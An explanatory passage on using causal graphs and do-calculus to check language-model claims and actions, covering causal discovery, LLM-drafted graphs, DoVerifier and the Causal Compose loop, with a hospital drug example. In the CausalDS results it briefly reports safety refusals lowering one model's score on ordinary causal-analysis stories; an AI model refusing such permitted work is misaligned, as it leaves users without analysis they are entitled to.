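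*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a round-trip check for translation errors. A language model translates a rule into formal language, translates the result back into ordinary language, and then formalises it again. A solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change of meaning as rules that passed. The system can also find which of the three steps went wrong and redo only that one.

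The method detects inconsistency, so it can miss a misreading that stays the same throughout. *FormalRx* (2026), which sorts translation errors into 28 categories, warns that translating back into ordinary language can hide an error made when the sentence was first formalised. For example, a translator that takes the hospital's sentence "the drug lowers recovery" as a comparison of treated and untreated patients would translate it back as "patients who get the drug recover less often". That reads like a fair paraphrase, and formalising it again gives the same comparison of 58% with 72%.

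## Where the causal model comes from and how it can be wrong

Each translated claim is checked against a causal graph, so a wrong graph can give wrong verdicts even when the translation is correct. The graph can come from experts, experiments, a language model or an algorithm that infers it from data. Where people know a system's rules exactly, they can also write the causal model as a program that simulates the system.

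### Experts

Drawing a causal graph takes subject experts and many small decisions. For a graph with eleven variables, the experts have to decide for each of 55 pairs whether one variable directly influences the other, and in which direction. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of this size for Alzheimer's disease, which connects facts such as age and education with measurements from brain scans. Five specialists each drew a version, and the versions differed substantially. The final graph keeps the 19 arrows that at least two of them drew, so it may contain arrows that three of the five left out.

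Leaving out an arrow from X to Y is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, while a drawn arrow allows an effect that may turn out to be tiny. The most damaging omission is a whole variable that nobody thought of or nobody recorded. In *Challenges in Statistics*, Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) describe a common way for causal studies to fail, in which researchers assume without good grounds that they have measured every relevant confounder.

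### Why data alone often cannot settle the arrows

*Causal discovery* algorithms infer a graph from records. The PC algorithm, long a standard choice, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent, or that become independent among records with the same values of some other variables. Other algorithms score each candidate graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and search for the one with the best score. Both kinds are better at finding links than at finding their direction.

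Suppose a hospital records whether each patient sleeps badly (X), is in pain (Y) and eats little (Z). Half the patients are in pain. Of those, 80% sleep badly and 80% eat little. Both figures are 20% for the other patients. Within each group, sleep and appetite are unrelated. Three causal graphs fit these records perfectly, but they don't all predict the same result if a sleeping aid made everyone sleep well.

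| Graph | Explanation | Share eating little if everyone slept well |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Bad sleep worsens pain, and pain spoils the appetite | 32% |
| X ← Y ← Z | Eating little worsens pain, and pain disturbs sleep | 50% |
| X ← Y → Z | Pain disturbs sleep and spoils the appetite | 50% |

The three graphs correspond to three ways of writing the same probabilities:

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y)

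Each graph implies just one independence, that X and Z are unrelated once Y is known. Statisticians call graphs that imply the same independencies *Markov equivalent*. Data from a million more patients would not help the hospital choose among them. Extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the random variation, can single out one graph, but that choice is only as reliable as the assumptions.

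A fourth arrangement can be identified from the data. If bad sleep and eating little each cause pain (X → Y ← Z), the two are unrelated across all patients but related among patients in pain. A patient who is in pain despite sleeping well is more likely to be eating little, since something must account for the pain. Cinelli and colleagues explain that only this graph fits such a pattern, provided that no other variables are involved and the independence does not result from effects that happen to cancel out. Algorithms look for these patterns, called *colliders*, and use them to work out the direction of neighbouring arrows.

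Real samples add further errors. Even a single test for conditional independence is statistically difficult, and PC runs many on the same data. Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, ran two algorithms on samples of 500 and 2,000 records from standard test networks. Between 36.5% and 49% of the links either had no direction or had one that tended to flip when the researchers resampled the data. Using the same records to choose the graph and then estimate an effect also makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. This matters for a checker like CIVeX, which approves actions based on a lower confidence bound.

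### Experiments

The hospital could answer its question about sleep with a randomized trial. If a coin toss decided who got the sleeping aid, appetite would improve under the first graph and stay the same under the other two. Distinguishing the second and third graphs would take another experiment that changed how much patients ate. A trial can also show that one variable affects another, but not whether the effect is direct.

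The main error with experiments is applying the results to people or conditions unlike those in the trial. Experiments can also be unethical or impractical. They are easiest to run in software, and Cinelli and colleagues note that large technology companies run hundreds of thousands a year.

### Simulators written as code

Some systems run on rules that people can write down, such as how orders reduce a warehouse's stock. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn such rules into a world model written as code. The paper's software, OpenWorld, accepts the program if it has the right form and runs on test cases without breaking conditions the user has declared, such as "stock never falls below zero". A second language model can also review the program.

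The advantage is that errors do not build up. If its errors are independent, a predictor that is wrong in 5% of steps gets a 20-step sequence entirely right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In tests on three small simulated worlds, the accepted programs predicted all 24 sequences of 20 steps exactly, while a language model predicting one step at a time got none right. Several of the researchers work for Quome, the company behind the software.

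These checks show that the program runs and meets the declared conditions, but not that its rules are correct. A warehouse program that subtracts each order twice could still pass if stock stays above zero. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a small 3-billion-parameter model to write the programs, every program passed the checks, but none was correct in all cases.

### Testing a graph against data

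The missing arrows in a causal graph imply predictions that can be checked against data, no matter who drew the graph. The graph X → Y → Z has no arrow between sleep and appetite, so it implies that among patients in pain, bad sleepers are no more likely than good sleepers to eat little. If the records show otherwise, the graph is wrong.

Few sizable graphs pass every such test, so *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) checks only whether a graph fits the data better than versions of itself with the variables shuffled, which is a low standard. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) tests graphs using rare, extreme events. In heavy traffic, its tests rejected a cloud service's graph for almost every anomaly, even though that graph did better than random. The same tests did not reject the graph of a laboratory light apparatus whose workings are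 well understood.

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) shows that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no testable implications. The hospital's drug graph is an example, because it connects severity, drug and recovery to one another. The three variables could be connected in any of six causal orders, and each resulting graph would fit the records equally well.

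A missing confounder can pass this way. If the hospital leaves severity out, its graph is drug → recovery. That graph has no missing arrow to test, so it passes however much data is collected, even though it puts the drug 14 points behind. A simple precaution is to require the graph to include every recorded column. A graph that included severity but gave it no arrows would fail immediately, because severe patients got the drug far more often than mild ones.

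If nobody recorded severity, the hospital would need indirect evidence that the graph is missing something. Suppose patients use one of two pharmacies, and one often runs short of the drug, so doctors there save it for the sickest patients. The graph pharmacy → drug → recovery predicts that treated patients recover equally often at both. But treated patients at the short-stocked pharmacy are sicker and recover less often, which shows that the graph is wrong. This test would not identify the missing factor, and most datasets have no variable that makes such a test possible. The usual fallback is to estimate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result.

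### The dispute over language models

A language model can draft a causal graph using only the names of the variables. This is attractive because the direction of causation is often clear from the names even when it can't be determined from the data. For example, anyone who knows what "smoking" and "lung cancer" mean knows that the arrow points from smoking to lung cancer.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should not be used to decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points, and should give only "non-decisional" support. Part of the paper's case is the theoretical argument that a language model's predictions follow the order of the words in a text, which need not match the order of causes. This is not a strong argument, since a model can learn from text that smoking causes cancer whatever order the words come in.

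Their experiments are stronger evidence, though they used models from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models were worse at spotting a causal relation in a passage when unrelated details separated the cause from the effect. Given columns of precise numbers, they identified related variables no better than chance. Wu and colleagues also tested a common way of combining the two sources, which adds a bonus to a graph's statistical score when the graph agrees with the language model. On 14 standard networks, the data corrected few of GPT-4's wrong suggestions.

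They propose that the language model only guide the search, by suggesting starting points and changes, while a statistical score determines which graph is chosen. With GPT-4 as the guide, this search did better than conventional ones. But the language model can still affect which graph is chosen. Standard scores rate Markov equivalent graphs equally, so for the sleep example the result would depend on the path of the search, which the language model guides. Before the search begins, the language model can also exclude pairs of variables that it classifies as unrelated.

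Newer work supports using language models to help determine the direction of causal links. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) combined three discovery algorithms with three small language models on 26 networks of 8 to 70 variables. For each pair of variables, each source assigns probabilities to the possible relationships, and a program averages them. If the algorithms give 40% to X → Y, 40% to Y → X and 20% to no link, and the language models give 90% to X → Y and 10% to no link, the averages are 65%, 20% and 15%, so the program draws X → Y.

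The algorithms found more of the true links than the language models did (80% against 60%), but the language models pointed more of the links they found in the right direction (96% against 77%). The combined graph beat the better of the two on 22 of the 26 networks. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding true arrows and penalises false ones, was 0.76, against 0.66 for the algorithms and 0.57 for the language models. The data were simulated, with no measurement errors or hidden variables, so the algorithms would probably do worse on real records.

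Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, give the strongest recent evidence on the other side. They asked 12 open-weight models, for every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs, whether the first directly causes the second. The models said yes far too often:

| True relation | Wrongly called a direct cause |
|---|---|
| The first affects the second only through other variables | 40.0% |
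| The arrow runs the other way | 36.0% |
| Any other pair without a direct arrow | 28.2% |

In the first two rows, the models stated at least 80% confidence in more than four in five of their errors. Larger models did better on most graphs but not on the largest graph, which has 186 variables with code-like names. The average F1 on that graph was 0.03. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) also reports that performance often collapses suddenly as graphs grow.

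Kumar and colleagues' 36% error rate on reversed arrows and Kitson and Constantinou's 96% accuracy on direction measure different things. Kumar and colleagues asked about each direction separately, so a model could answer yes to both. Kitson and Constantinou looked only at true links that the language models had found, and took whichever direction got more support across 18 answers. Together, the results suggest that language models are fairly good at identifying which of two linked variables comes first but poor at determining whether a direct link exists. This fits Kitson and Constantinou's error analysis, in which only 7% of the language models' false arrows were reversed versions of true ones, while 31% skipped over an intermediate variable and 30% joined two effects of a common cause.

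Mohsin and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from knowledge rather than from simply giving every arrow a direction. An algorithm loses points for each arrow it leaves undirected, so even random directions improve its score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.08 higher in F1 than random directions across five networks, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.15, but a higher average score does not mean that a graph is correct. The researchers also had programs collect sets of plausible graphs for later use. The true graph was in the set in only 3 of 80 planned tasks, and advice about which graphs to discard cannot recover the true graph if it is missing.

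They also calculated how many graphs with known answers are needed to certify a language model's arrows. To guarantee with 95% confidence that on average no more than a tenth of the accepted arrows are wrong, their formula requires at least 150 such graphs, even if the model makes no mistakes on them. A different bound reduces this to 29 in the error-free case. Few organisations have even 29 verified graphs of their own field.

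Memorisation makes many of the published scores hard to interpret. The Asia network, a small graph about lung disease, was a standard test long before language models existed. When Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 the network's name and variables, it reproduced every arrow. They therefore compared Asia with the Alzheimer's graph, published after the model's training data ended. A language-model method scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Using its answers as a starting point for the PC algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that the newer gpt-5-nano could also recite Asia almost perfectly, but recalled little or nothing of four other networks. Memorisation does not explain every good result, however. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's reading of variable descriptions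 with statistical tests, probed its model for knowledge of the benchmarks and found no sign of it.

Other hybrids try to limit the harm from bad suggestions. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) learns from the data how much weight to give them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, language-model suggestions raised its score for separating true links from false ones by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) uses guesses to guide an algorithm's statistical tests while preserving the guarantee of a correct result given enough data. This is close to the role that Wu and colleagues would allow.

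### When the generator writes the graph that checks it

If the same language model advises on the drug and draws the causal graph used to check the advice, it may well leave severity out of both. The checker's approval then shows only that the advice is consistent with the language model's assumptions.

Tests of the graph against records tend to miss the mistakes that language models usually make. An extra arrow removes a prediction that the records could contradict, so the graphs with too many arrows that Kumar and colleagues found are especially hard to refute. A reversed arrow often leaves the predictions unchanged. Having a second language model draw the graph gives some protection, but models trained on similar text may have the same gaps.

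Breaking the circle requires information from outside the generator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, get it from experiments in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes causal links, such as one from trees to wood and a mistaken one from trees to stone. To test the first, the program surrounds a player with trees, has it chop one down and checks whether its wood supply changes. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) describes ADAM, a similar agent for Minecraft itself, which removes an item and checks whether an action still has the same result. Games make this easy because a failed experiment harms nobody. In a hospital, the outside information would have to come from trials, or from doctors who review the graph arrow by arrow.

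### Keeping the model up to date

A correct model can become wrong when the world changes, a problem known as *model drift*. The hospital's model has one rule for who gets the drug and another for who recovers, and either can change without the other. Suppose a new guideline leads doctors to treat half of the mild patients and half of the severe ones. In the raw figures, the drug goes from 14 points behind to 10 points ahead, while the adjusted estimate stays at 10 points ahead. Bazgir and colleagues give this kind of stability as a reason for using causal models. But if the disease becomes resistant to the drug, the recovery rule is out of date, and the checker will keep approving a treatment that no longer works.

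Prediction errors can reveal this if the hospital keeps recording outcomes. The model expects about 50 of the next 100 severe patients who get the drug to recover. If only 35 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance would produce a number that low less than once in 500 times. If the other three groups still match their predictions, the hospital knows which rate to estimate again. If variables that used to be independent are now related, new estimates will not be enough, and the hospital needs to recheck the graph itself.

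A causal graph can be wrong even when its prediction errors are small. A model that never included severity predicts that 58% of treated and 72% of untreated patients will recover, and both predictions will stay accurate as long as doctors prescribe as before. The mistake becomes visible only if the hospital acts on the model and stops giving the drug, because 60% of patients then recover instead of the expected 72%. If the checker wrongly rejects a new treatment, the mistake may never be found, because no patient receives the treatment and so no outcome can contradict the model.

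## Checking a causal claim against a causal graph

Even a correct graph helps a checker only if the generator makes causal mistakes that the graph can expose. The rate at which language models make such mistakes has changed a great deal since 2023, and the best-known benchmarks no longer measure it well.

### How often language models err unaided

For some time the usual test was CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no causal questions. Each question contains a short story, the causal graph in words and the probabilities needed to answer it. Guessing gets half of them right. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models of several generations on 9,866 newly generated questions. GPT-4 got 71% right, and GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning got 95%.

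Clarke and colleagues doubt that the high scores reflect causal reasoning. A model can answer many of the questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using surface features such as those two numbers and the presence of the word "increase". Deleting the graph and the background from the questions lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. This mainly shows that CLadder rarely requires the graph, since a competent reasoner could take the same shortcut. The fragility of the models' answers is stronger evidence against causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly until "hard" was removed from "hard-working", after which it answered wrongly almost every time. CLadder also supplies everything the answer requires, so, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal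 Caution* (2026) points out, it does not test whether a model can tell if the evidence warrants a causal claim.

Two studies report conflicting scores on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Clarke and colleagues measured 52% for GPT-5.5, no better than guessing, while *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports 84% for the same model and 77% to 86% across six leading models. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and prompting affects scores on this test. *CounterBench* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that the older GPT-4o answered every basic question correctly when guided through its reasoning. But GPT-5.5 still scored only 50% in Clarke and colleagues' test when it could reason first, so the prompt may not fully explain the gap between the two studies.

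In Corr2Cause, another early benchmark, a model reads which of up to six variables are correlated or independent and decides whether a causal statement follows. The correct answer is yes only if the statement holds in every Markov equivalent graph. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 85 out of 100 for GPT-5.4-mini and 77.5 for Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen's score rose to 86.5 when it had to write the graph in a fixed format before answering. It did worse when it wrote the same analysis as prose than when it answered directly. When the researchers hid the original question's data and substituted a graph that implied the opposite answer, the model switched its answer in 90% of cases. Most of its remaining mistakes came from building the graph.

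The best recent evidence comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which tested twelve agents on tasks closer to real analysis. An agent gets a story, tabular data and a causal question, and can write and run code. Some questions have no answer because the effect is not identifiable, and the agent then has to abstain. The table shows results for seven agents on questions with a discrete answer, such as the direction of an effect.

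| Model | Correct, realistic exam | Correct, hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam, and the researchers built the hard exam without stories that triggered refusals. The two exams also contain different mixes of questions, which is how some models could score higher on the hard exam.

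All twelve agents recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when the graph did not support that claim. On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra made this error in about 4% of the cases that tested abstention, and the other agents made it in roughly 22% to 65%. The agents were also overconfident in their numerical estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and three quarters of the misses came from intervals that were in the right place but too narrow.

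A checker therefore has few errors to catch when GPT-6 Astra answers ordinary questions of this kind, but many when most other models do. The errors also occur in deciding whether and how the data can answer a question, which is mechanical once the graph is fixed. Leban and colleagues used existing programs for this step when they prepared the answer key. A system could use a language model to read the story and such a program to make the decision. It would probably do less well on a hospital's notes than on these stories, which the researchers generated from known graphs and checked against them.

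### The three rules of do-calculus

The programs that make this decision are based on *do-calculus*, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting formulas that contain interventions. Each rule allows one change to a formula if two sets of variables are independent in an altered copy of the graph, meaning that every path between them is blocked. A known variable blocks a path that runs through it unless it is a collider on that path. A collider blocks the path only while it and everything it influences are unknown.

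In the formulas below, y stands for the outcome, x for variables that someone has already set, z for the variables the rule changes, and w for any other observed variables. The examples add the pharmacy to the hospital's graph of severity, drug and recovery, connected by a single arrow from pharmacy to drug.

Rule 1 adds or removes an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The first rule of do-calculus allows Z to be dropped from P(Y | do(X), Z, W) if Y and Z are independent given X and W in the graph with all arrows into X deleted. For example, suppose a patient's pharmacy is linked to recovery only through whether the patient gets the drug. If the hospital decides who gets the drug, the pharmacy carries no information about recovery, so P(recovery | do(drug), pharmacy) equals P(recovery | do(drug)).

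Rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

The second rule of do-calculus allows an intervention on Z to be replaced with an observation of Z if Y and Z are independent given X and W after the arrows into X and out of Z are deleted. Suppose severity affects both who gets a drug and who recovers. Deleting the arrow from drug to recovery leaves only the back-door path through severity, and conditioning on severity blocks that path. Among patients of known severity, the probability of recovery is therefore the same whether the drug is assigned by intervention or observed to have been taken: P(recovery | do(drug), severity) = P(recovery | drug, severity).

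Rule 3 adds or removes an intervention:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The rule applies if Y and Z are independent given X and W in a modified graph. To build it, one first deletes the arrows into X. In the graph that remains, one then deletes the arrows into each Z variable that is not a direct or indirect cause of anything in W. In effect, the rule lets one drop an intervention that cannot affect the outcome. For example, giving the drug does not change how ill a patient was beforehand, so P(severity | do(drug)) = P(severity).

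Two of these rules are enough to derive the back-door adjustment that gave the hospital its 10-point benefit. With d for drug, r for recovery and s for severity, the steps are:

P(r | do(d)) = Σ_s P(r | do(d), s) P(s | do(d)), by ordinary probability

= Σ_s P(r | d, s) P(s | do(d)), by Rule 2

= Σ_s P(r | d, s) P(s), by Rule 3

The last line contains no *do*, so the hospital can compute every term from its records. The rules are also complete, so if no sequence of them can remove the *do* from a formula, the effect is not identifiable from that graph.

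### DoVerifier

*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, by He, Huang and colleagues, describes a program called DoVerifier that applies these rules to formulas written by a language model. It takes the generated formula, a causal graph and a target formula, and searches for a way to turn the generated formula into the target.

Suppose the generator writes P(recovery | do(drug), severity, pharmacy) and the target is P(recovery | drug, severity). DoVerifier first puts both into a standard form, so that the order of the variables makes no difference. It then applies every rule whose condition holds in the graph and compares each new formula with the target. If none matches, it applies the rules again to the new formulas, skipping any it has already checked. Here Rule 1 removes the pharmacy and Rule 2 turns do(drug) into drug, so the program finds the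 target after two steps and returns them as a derivation. If it reaches its step limit or runs out of new formulas, it returns nothing. This method, *breadth-first search*, tries everything one step away before anything two steps away, so it finds the shortest derivation.

He and colleagues first tested the program on more than 10,000 pairs of formulas, which they made by applying one to four rules at random. It recognised every pair as equivalent within a limit of five steps. Because all the pairs were equivalent by construction, this test could not have revealed a tendency to accept wrong formulas. They address this with a proof of *soundness*. The program uses a rule only where the graph permits it, so any derivation it returns is valid for that graph.

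In the second test, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered CLadder questions, and each wrote out a graph and a formula. The researchers compared the formulas with CLadder's reference answers using exact text matching, a judgement by GPT-4o, and DoVerifier with a limit of 20 steps. The last column gives DoVerifier's score after the models had one chance to revise their formulas.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
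|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The paper counts a formula as correct if it is derivable, which is what DoVerifier tests, so exact match could not have scored higher. The comparison still shows how many correct formulas the other methods reject. Of the formulas from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 90% were derivable but GPT-4o accepted only 66%, so it must have rejected at least 24 derivable formulas out of every 100 it judged. Most of the equivalences that DoVerifier recovered exchanged an intervention for an observation.

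The test does not measure how often each method accepts wrong formulas, which matters at least as much in a checker. The paper's examples suggest that measures of textual similarity would do badly on this. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, gives the formula P(Y) a score of 0.91 out of 1 when the correct formula is P(Y | X).

To give feedback, DoVerifier examines the model's own graph and formula, without the reference answer, and adds a hint to the prompt, such as a warning against holding a mediator fixed. All four models improved, but He and colleagues concede that some of the gain may come from simply asking again, and they ran no comparison to separate the two effects. The hints are also cruder than the search, and the proof of soundness does not cover them. For example, P(recovery | do(drug), severity) is a correct and useful formula, but severity meets the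 paper's condition for a hint to consider do(severity), even though no hospital can set how ill its patients are. Severity also meets the condition for a warning that conditioning on it may bias the result, when doing so actually removes the bias.

None of this is strong evidence about current models. He et al. note that some frontier models are already close to the maximum on CLadder, whose graphs have only a few variables. The case for a symbolic check now rests on larger graphs and the guarantee a derivation gives.

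### Checking the form and the number of the hospital claim

A correct formula does not ensure a correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote a derivable formula for 90% of the CLadder questions in He and colleagues' test, but in Clarke and colleagues' test it got only 56% of the yes-or-no answers right. Only He and colleagues included worked examples in their prompts, so the gap does not measure arithmetic errors. Still, a checker needs to test both the form of the analysis and the number in the claim.

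Sawarni and colleagues score the form and the number separately, and a checker could use their criteria. For the form, an analysis must adjust for at least a smallest sufficient set of variables and must not adjust for any variable that would introduce bias, such as a mediator or a collider. For the number, one of their tests detects the worst kind of disagreement, in which the generator's confidence interval and the reference interval lie entirely on opposite sides of zero.

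The claim that the drug lowers recovery by 14 points fails both tests. The smallest sufficient adjustment set in the hospital's graph is severity, but the claim is based on an unadjusted estimate. The generator used P(recovery | drug) instead of P(recovery | do(drug)). Rule 2 cannot convert one into the other because the back-door path through severity is open. No other rule applies to P(recovery | drug) in this graph either, so DoVerifier's search ends immediately. The claimed effect also disagrees with the adjusted estimate. The 95% interval for the claimed effect runs from about −20 to −8 points, while the adjusted estimate of +10 points has an interval from about +4 to +16.

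The checker can calculate its own estimate by deriving the adjustment formula and applying it to the records, or by running the causal model as a program. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) illustrates the second method with a clinical example much like the hospital's. One short program keeps only the patients who received a given treatment and reproduces the misleading comparison. Another assigns the treatment regardless of the patient's type of case and estimates the causal effect.

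Each test catches errors that the other misses. Suppose the generator reports that it adjusted for severity but weights the mild and severe groups by their shares among treated and untreated patients. It lists the right adjustment variables but gets −14 again, so only a check of the number catches the mistake. Now suppose the generator looks only at mild patients and reports a benefit of 10 points for the whole hospital. That number is right only because the drug happens to help both groups equally. If the drug did nothing for severe patients, the same method would still give 10, but the true average would be 5. A test of form rejects the method whether or not the drug helps severe patients.

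The generator often gives its claim as a sentence, without a formula or a list of variables. The checker can then test the direction and size of the claimed effect, but it has no analysis to examine. Requiring the generator to submit its formula with its conclusion solves this, although the model may not have used that formula to reach the conclusion.

### What a pass proves

A derivation proves that the generated formula equals the target in every causal model that fits the graph. Whether that makes the claim true depends on the target and the graph.

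He and colleagues used the benchmark's reference answer as the target in their tests. A hospital has no reference answer, so a program has to translate the question into a target, which carries the same risk of treating an intervention as an observation.

A wrong graph can undo the guarantee. In the CLadder test, the small models supplied their own graphs, and DoVerifier took them as given. Suppose the hospital's generator submits a graph with the single arrow drug → recovery. Deleting the arrow out of the drug leaves no path between the two variables, so Rule 2 applies and P(recovery | do(drug)) equals P(recovery | drug). DoVerifier would return a valid one-step derivation, and the hospital would have a formal proof that the 14-point deficit is the drug's effect. He and colleagues warn that formal correctness makes a claim valid in practice only if the graph is accurate, and they intend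 the program for evaluation and diagnosis, not for automating causal decisions.

The program is also limited in which claims it can handle, because its formal language covers single terms such as P(recovery | drug, severity) but not sums. It can confirm the two substitutions in the derivation of the back-door adjustment one at a time, but it cannot represent the full adjustment formula. Leban and colleagues' answer key relies on more general programs that decide whether an effect is identifiable. A checker for numerical claims would need a similar program.

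A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one because DoVerifier returns the same empty result whether it has tried every formula or reached its step limit. The difference hardly matters in a small graph, where a program can try every formula. With one fixed outcome, every other variable in a formula is absent, observed or set by intervention, so the hospital's three variables allow only 3², or 9, formulas. Eleven variables allow about 59,000, and thirty allow about 69 trillion. If a search of a graph that large stops early, it has not shown that the claim is false. A checker that treats every empty result as a rejection will block some correct claims because their derivations are long.

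One counterexample is enough to show that two formulas differ. It has to be a causal model that fits the graph and gives the formulas different values. The hospital's figures provide one, since P(recovery | drug) is 58% and P(recovery | do(drug)) is 70%. For larger graphs, a program could fill in the probabilities at random, calculate both formulas, and reject the claim if the values differ. If it finds neither a derivation nor a counterexample within its time limit, it should report that the check was inconclusive.

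## Checking a proposed action by predicting its effects

To check a proposed action, a program has to predict its result and decide whether that result is acceptable, whereas it can check a claim about a drug against an estimate from existing records. The program can base its predictions on logs of what followed similar actions, and language models are good at learning from such sequences. But someone else usually chose the logged actions, often for reasons the logs don't record.

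### Why logs can mispredict an agent's own actions

Suppose a company's engineers restart a database server only after calling colleagues to make sure nobody is using it. The logs record the restarts but not the calls, and almost no restart causes trouble. A model trained on these logs correctly predicts that the engineers' next restart will be harmless. But if an agent relies on this prediction and restarts the server at noon without calling anyone, it cuts off everyone using the server.

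Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. An agent then uses the model to choose a box. The model favors neither box, so the agent picks at random. Whichever box the agent picks, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

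With θ for the prize's location and *a* for the chosen box, the two predictions are:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

The first formula treats the choice of box as evidence about where the prize is, which was right for the expert's choices but is wrong for the agent's. The second formula is the back-door adjustment from the hospital example, with the prize's location in place of severity.

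The same thing can happen in text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. It then treats its own guess as evidence and keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said that the menu is tacos.

The two predictions agree if the agent can see where the prize is before it chooses. Madapathi makes the same point about fully observed systems. Software agents may meet this condition more often than doctors do, because a company can log a language-model agent's prompt and its record of earlier steps, which together contain most of what influenced its choice, while logs of people's decisions are rarely as complete.

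When something is hidden, the agent also needs to know the causal order. If a stagehand put the prize into whichever box the expert opened, the recordings would be identical, but the prediction of certain success would be correct for the agent too.

An agent can also learn from its own results. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that retraining on the correct distribution removes this kind of delusion. It recommends learning from recordings first, so that the model can pick up the rules of the task and need fewer trials of its own. Some of those trials will still have bad outcomes, and checking an action's predicted effects is meant to avoid such trials when the action involves a database server or a hospital drug.

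A model that is accurate on average can still fail when a planner chooses among its predictions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, describe this as a long-known problem that recent work on world models rarely measures. The planner picks the action with the best predicted result, and that action may rank highest because the model overestimates it. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the forecasts of their profit have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. The top-ranked action will look, on average, about $15,000 better than it is. Yu and colleagues therefore want developers to test how well such models predict the results of alternative actions from the same starting point, and to give less weight to how realistic the predictions look.

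### The Causal Compose loop

Causal Compose, the system by Song and Cai in which a language model revises actions with bad predicted effects, divides the agent's surroundings into modules. Each module has its own small model of how its state changes, and a causal graph connects the modules. Suppose an online shop has modules for payment, stock and shipping, with arrows from payment to shipping and from stock to shipping. The customer wants an order sent today. The system then works through seven steps:

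1. *Propose.* The language model suggests shipping the order.
2. *Check.* The program looks up the modules with arrows into shipping and finds that the payment has not gone through. It sends the proposal back, and the language model suggests charging the customer's card first.
3. *Predict.* The payment module's model predicts that the order's status will change to "paid". The program passes this change along the arrow and predicts that shipping will become "ready".
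4. *Gate.* The prerequisites are in place and the predicted effects do not conflict with the task, so the program allows the charge.
5. *Execute.* The agent charges the card.
6. *Verify.* The program compares the new state with the predicted one. If shipping is still "on hold", the difference between the two shows that the model missed something.
7. *Feed back.* The new state and the difference go into the language model's next decision. They also serve as new evidence about the arrow from payment to shipping.

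The system repeats this loop until the task ends. It verifies each action after taking it, so verification can improve the next decision but cannot undo a mistaken payment. Only the checks before execution protect against irreversible mistakes, and those checks depend on the graph and the modules' models.

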